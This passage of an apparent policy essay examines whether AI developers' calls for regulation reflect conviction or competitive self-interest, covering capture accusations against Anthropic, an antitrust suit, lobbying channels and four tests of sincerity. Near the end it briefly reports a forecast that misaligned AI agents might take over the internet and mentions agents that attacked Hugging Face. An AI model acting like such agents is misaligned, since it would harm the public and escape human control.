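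But the licensing result rests on only seven positions, and the leaders in the two rows are different companies. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, when it led, and opposed a power to block releases in 2026, when it was less than a point behind the leader. If a licence is valuable to companies at the front, OpenAI should have wanted it both times.

The strictness of a rule explains more about how far each company will go in supporting it. The companies' plans from the summer of 2026 ranged from Anthropic's, the strictest, to Meta's, the mildest. A mild rule therefore separates Meta from the others, and a stricter one separates OpenAI from Anthropic. Scores of +1 and −1 don't show these differences, because they depend on which rules legislators happened to propose.

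A year earlier, *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* reached the bleaker conclusion that every American frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. That was a fair summary then, but Anthropic's later support for the Massachusetts evaluations makes it partly out of date.

### A stronger test

No published study seems to have correlated developers' capability with their positions on a set of rules. The closest attempts collect developers' positions without testing what predicts them. Pielemeier and colleagues also compare Microsoft's 2023 blueprint with plans from 2026, so the positions they compare are not from the same period. The Future of Life Institute covers more bills, but its panel grades policy positions together with nine other indicators of openness and gives no separate score for stance.

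A better study would score every position that a developer took on a state or federal AI bill, with at least two people scoring each letter without knowing the company's rank. It could then fit an equation such as

stance = a + b + β × gap,

where a is the developer's usual attitude to rules, b is how much support the particular bill attracts from all developers, and the gap is how many points the developer was behind the leader on the date of its letter. The critics' theory predicts that β is negative, so that a company becomes less supportive as it falls behind. If conviction decides, β should be close to zero and the values of a should differ widely.

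This would need far more data than nine rules supply. If the higher-ranked developer really is the more supportive one in 63% of comparisons, as in the pooled table, a study would need a little over 100 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. The 43 existing comparisons are far from independent, and more bills would help only if developers' ranks also kept changing.

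Language models could do much of the reading. Conway and colleagues used one to classify corporate statements, and two of the researchers checked its answers by hand on 119 events involving Disney, Johnson & Johnson and Verizon. Their method would need changes to suit AI bills, because it allowed only "support" or "oppose", whereas many developers' letters offer support if legislators amend the bill. In the check on that question, the model returned "support" all 69 times, so there is little evidence of how well it would recognise opposition.

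## How to read a developer's call for regulation

The average link between rank and stance across nine rules is weak, so it helps little in judging one company's letter about one bill. Most people start by asking what the company stands to gain. David Sacks, first as the White House's AI adviser and then as co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has answered that question the same way about Anthropic since 2025.

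### The capture charge

In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. The libertarian magazine Reason had made a similar argument that June, after Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its article *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* warned that Anthropic would face less competition if he got his way.

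Sacks became more specific on 30 November 2026, when Amodei called for audits, embedded evaluators and a waiting period between models. VandeHei and Allen quote his reply that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially if a lab sells only one family of models. That last point goes beyond the usual complaint about fixed costs, because a firm that builds forty custom models for business customers might need forty assessments, while a developer with one family has only that family to assess.

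A safety law's effect on start-ups depends heavily on where it sets its threshold. Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A start-up that trains with 10^24 operations today and doubles that every year would cross the threshold in a little over three years. But Anthropic's June framework also had a revenue-or-spending test. If a federal law kept that test, most start-ups would stay exempt however much computation they used.

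Sacks has said that some of the ideas in Anthropic's October draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). So part of his objection is to the bill's threshold, which legislators could raise. But a higher threshold would exempt more of the smaller models, which people can download, customise and strip of their safeguards.

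His alternative is product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes but needs no approval to sell it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return. Liability is easier on small firms, since a start-up that harms no one pays no damages. It works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $500 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

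People who accuse developers of seeking regulatory capture also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists own stakes in start-ups. Cohere, the smaller developer that Aidan Gomez runs, has pushed back when competitors with better models called for regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) question the sincerity of capture accusations that suit the accuser, such as those from Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun.

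### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic first responded to the accusation of "regulatory capture" by stressing its agreement with the government. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei rebutted the charge and cited common ground with Vice President JD Vance, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

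None of this shows whether the rules Anthropic backed would hurt start-ups, but the text of those rules is better evidence. The full duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also sells its models to start-ups, so it would lose customers if regulation put them out of business.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. This is poor evidence of a plan, because Baker was repeating what other people had told him and Amodei disputed his comments on X. Fortune (2026) pointed out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, though an industry can thrive while its smallest firms disappear.

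Amodei gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy the safety practices of a successful company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best when the company setting the example is in first place, although he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field.

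If Amodei is right, a company might seek the lead because it wants influence over safety, so a link between rank and stance could run in the opposite direction from the one critics assume. His belief is also convenient for the head of a company that wants to win. An outsider could not tell the two motives apart until safety and winning came into conflict. Amodei says they often have, and that Anthropic gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" as a result.

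In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei gives another explanation for why Anthropic asked for more regulation as its models improved. He writes that measures such as transparency laws had "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology. On this account, the politics changed while Anthropic's opinion stayed roughly the same. This explanation fits Anthropic's 2023 request for compulsory outside testing better than it fits the company's caution about SB 1047 a year later.

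### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had published his first call for slower development six days earlier.

Collusion would benefit all four companies at their customers' expense, unlike capture, which would benefit a leader at its rivals' expense. In the earlier two-firm example, if both developers agree to each cut output by a tenth, the price rises from 50 to 55, the leader's profit from 900 to 945 and the follower's from 400 to 450. A leader and a follower could therefore both support a slowdown for selfish reasons. The comparison is loose, though, because a company that delays its next model can keep selling the current one to as many people as want it.

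The companies had already disagreed about how much the law limited their cooperation on safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Anthropic raised the antitrust worry before the lawsuit, in a 2024 filing that asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead (2025) quotes the filing in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and analyses several kinds of joint work, including an agreement to pause development once a model crosses a safety threshold. He lists restrictions on output as one of the antitrust concerns, and argues that the possibility of a case may deter companies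 from cooperating even if they would win it.

American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, but not private agreements to slow development. A developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has a legal reason to prefer legislation, and so does one that wants the benefits of a cartel without the legal risk. Because either motive is possible, legislators should examine how a slowdown would affect prices and competition before they require one.

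### Critics who want stricter rules

Some supporters of regulation also distrust the leading developers. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, and it supports Amodei's later request for a law.

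A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and published on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

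Amodei's essay of 30 November deals with the same tension. He admits that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but thinks its record justifies the strategy. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

It is fair to hold the February decision against a company that asks for trust. But the statement is a judgment on Anthropic's conduct, and its signatories would probably disagree about almost any bill Anthropic supported. It gives legislators a reason to check the company's claims but doesn't help them decide whether to vote for the rules Anthropic wants.

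The AI Now Institute accuses much of the industry of a different kind of insincerity. It argues that companies persuaded the government to base its oversight on their own expertise, such as through voluntary testing agreements, and then fought the modest legal duties in SB 1047. If this is the usual pattern, there is more reason to worry that a developer will quietly weaken the rules it requests than that its request will succeed.

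### What experts say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues' study gives this second worry some support. Most information about lobbying is private, so in January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people who could see it, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They contacted nobody who then worked for a general-purpose AI developer. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often.

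| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which risks officials discuss and offer their own safety policies as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Companies supply money and computing power that researchers depend on |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable examples |
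| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers as the real experts |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies shape coverage that officials read |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One said that barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs," since the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. Another thought developers were not yet trying to protect their markets because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, which according to Karpf had two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026.

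A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because this spares them new spending while forcing competitors up to their level. This is close to raising rivals' costs, and it is the best explanation I have seen of why a leading developer that is already careful might back a mild rule for selfish reasons. Such a law could still make the careless companies safer.

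Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A selfish request is not capture if it fails or produces a good law, but lobbying that makes a good law useless is. By this definition, the American developers' campaign against European duties on general-purpose models deserves as much suspicion as OpenAI's request for licences did. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time.

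*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use safety research as an argument. It shows that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called the science of testing AI "nascent." In 2024 Anthropic gave this as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yet companies seem to consider the science mature enough for self-regulation, since they present their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards under their own voluntary policies.

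The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to add exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Meta calls its Llama models open source, though critics dispute the label, so it stood to benefit if legislators accepted a loose definition of the term.

Testing was immature in 2024, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying. One way to tell whether a company that cites immature science is sincere or stalling is to see whether it drops the argument as the science improves. Anthropic had dropped it by 2026, when it supported compulsory evaluations in Massachusetts. In September 2026, Google was still objecting that no testing standards existed.

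A newer study is broader but has weaker evidence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable place to look for methods, but they can't show how often a method changed a law.

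### Why a selfish motive does not refute a rule

Suppose a developer asks for a law that requires every company to test whether its models can help someone build a biological weapon. The developer already runs most of these tests, so the law would cost it only $2 million a year. Each of its four rivals would pay $10 million a year, so together they would bear $40 million of the $42 million total.

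The developer's motive doesn't affect whether the law is a good one. If the tests reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, they are worth $100 million a year and the law is good, even if the developer wanted it only to hurt its rivals. If they reduce the chance by only a tenth of a point, they are worth $10 million a year, which makes the law a bad one however sincere the developer is.

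A selfish motive can still be a sign of a cost that the calculation left out. If the law drove a rival from the market and customers then paid $70 million a year more, the total cost would be $112 million, and even the better of the two laws would fail. A legislator who suspects a selfish motive should look for that kind of harm and base the decision on it.

Reason's article inadvertently shows the difference between questioning a developer's motives and judging its proposal. It attacks Amodei's motives at length, but it also quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute, who says that national transparency regulation, which Amodei was asking for, is "absolutely the way to go." Mittelsteadt objected to leaving the matter to fifty states. That argument is about the policy and would be just as strong if a charity had proposed the national rule.

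In the supply-chain model of Laufer and colleagues, companies profit from the standards that improve safety, so a regulator who rejected every rule that companies profit from would have to reject those standards too.

### When motive matters

In the biological-weapons example, someone had to estimate how much the tests reduce the danger. If only people who work for the developer can make that estimate, the legislator is relying on the developer's honesty, and the developer's motive becomes relevant again. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know little about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

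Two of Anthropic's recent warnings show how much this can vary. On 30 November it disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that outside experts judged the attack impractical with existing computing power but were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Cryptographers can check such a result themselves, so Anthropic's motives for announcing it hardly matter.

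In September, by contrast, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Part of this claim rests on public evidence, because outsiders had investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The rest is a forecast about how fast unreleased models will improve, and only a few companies have the data to make it. A reader should give such a forecast less weight the more its author gains from being believed, and should support rules that let outsiders see the data, since those rules are worth having whether or not the forecast is honest.

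### Four tests

A reader can't observe a company's motive but can check several things that a sincere supporter and an opportunist would probably do differently.

1. Does the rule bind its sponsor more than its rivals? The thresholds show whom it covers, and companies' existing practices show who would have to change. A sponsor that would pay the most is probably not trying to raise its rivals' costs. One that would pay the least may be an opportunist, or may simply have been careful already.
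2. Does the support survive in the bill's text? Wei and colleagues' experts described companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad definition of open source and a higher computing threshold. A company can praise a bill's aims while its amendments remove the penalties.
3. Do the company's private lobbying and its trade groups match its public position? Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They add that trade associations generally oppose AI rules and that large members may have more control over what an association says.
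4. Does the company bear the cost before the law requires it? A voluntary cost is most convincing if rivals don't share it and outsiders can verify it.

Amodei's November proposals do well on the first test in one respect, because the wait of 60 to 90 days between models would hold back the leader at least as much as anyone else. Audits and embedded evaluators are closer to what Sacks describes, since Anthropic can easily afford them. The threshold will determine how many small companies also have to pay for them.

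Anthropic does worse on the second and third tests. Amodei's essay is an "early outline" with no statutory text, and the company's leaked October draft would have made it difficult for the government to block a model. Anthropic's public request was much stronger than its private one. The company has promised to revise the draft, and the next version will be better evidence of what it wants than another essay would be.

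On the fourth test, Anthropic has made some real sacrifices. In September it committed, without waiting for its rivals, to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and it has since begun working with those evaluators. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Leads on the Epoch index typically last about seven weeks, so a company could lose first place through such a delay. But Karpf notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale of shares, and EconoTimes reports that the investment firm Wedbush expects Amodei's letter to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the training anyway.

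Meta, a follower in the capability race, proposed a plan in August 2026 that fails the first test. The plan would give officials early access to every developer's models but no say over their release. Meta also asked for legal protection for distillation, which would help it at the expense of rivals with better models.

There is no bill to compare with Meta's plan. Meta passes the third test because it belongs to trade groups that opposed compulsory audits in Illinois, and its own plan doesn't require them. This consistency shows that Meta is fairly open about what it wants, but it doesn't make the plan safer. On the fourth test, Meta has said that its independent board will check its releases against safety criteria, but it has not announced a delay like Anthropic's, and Zuckerberg opposes even short delays.

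On these tests, Anthropic deserves more credit than Meta for what it has given up, and Meta deserves more credit for saying the same thing through every channel. A legislator would still have to work out whether 60 to 90 days is long enough to find a dangerous flaw in a new model. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are better placed to judge that than either company's chief executive, provided they are free to publish what they find.
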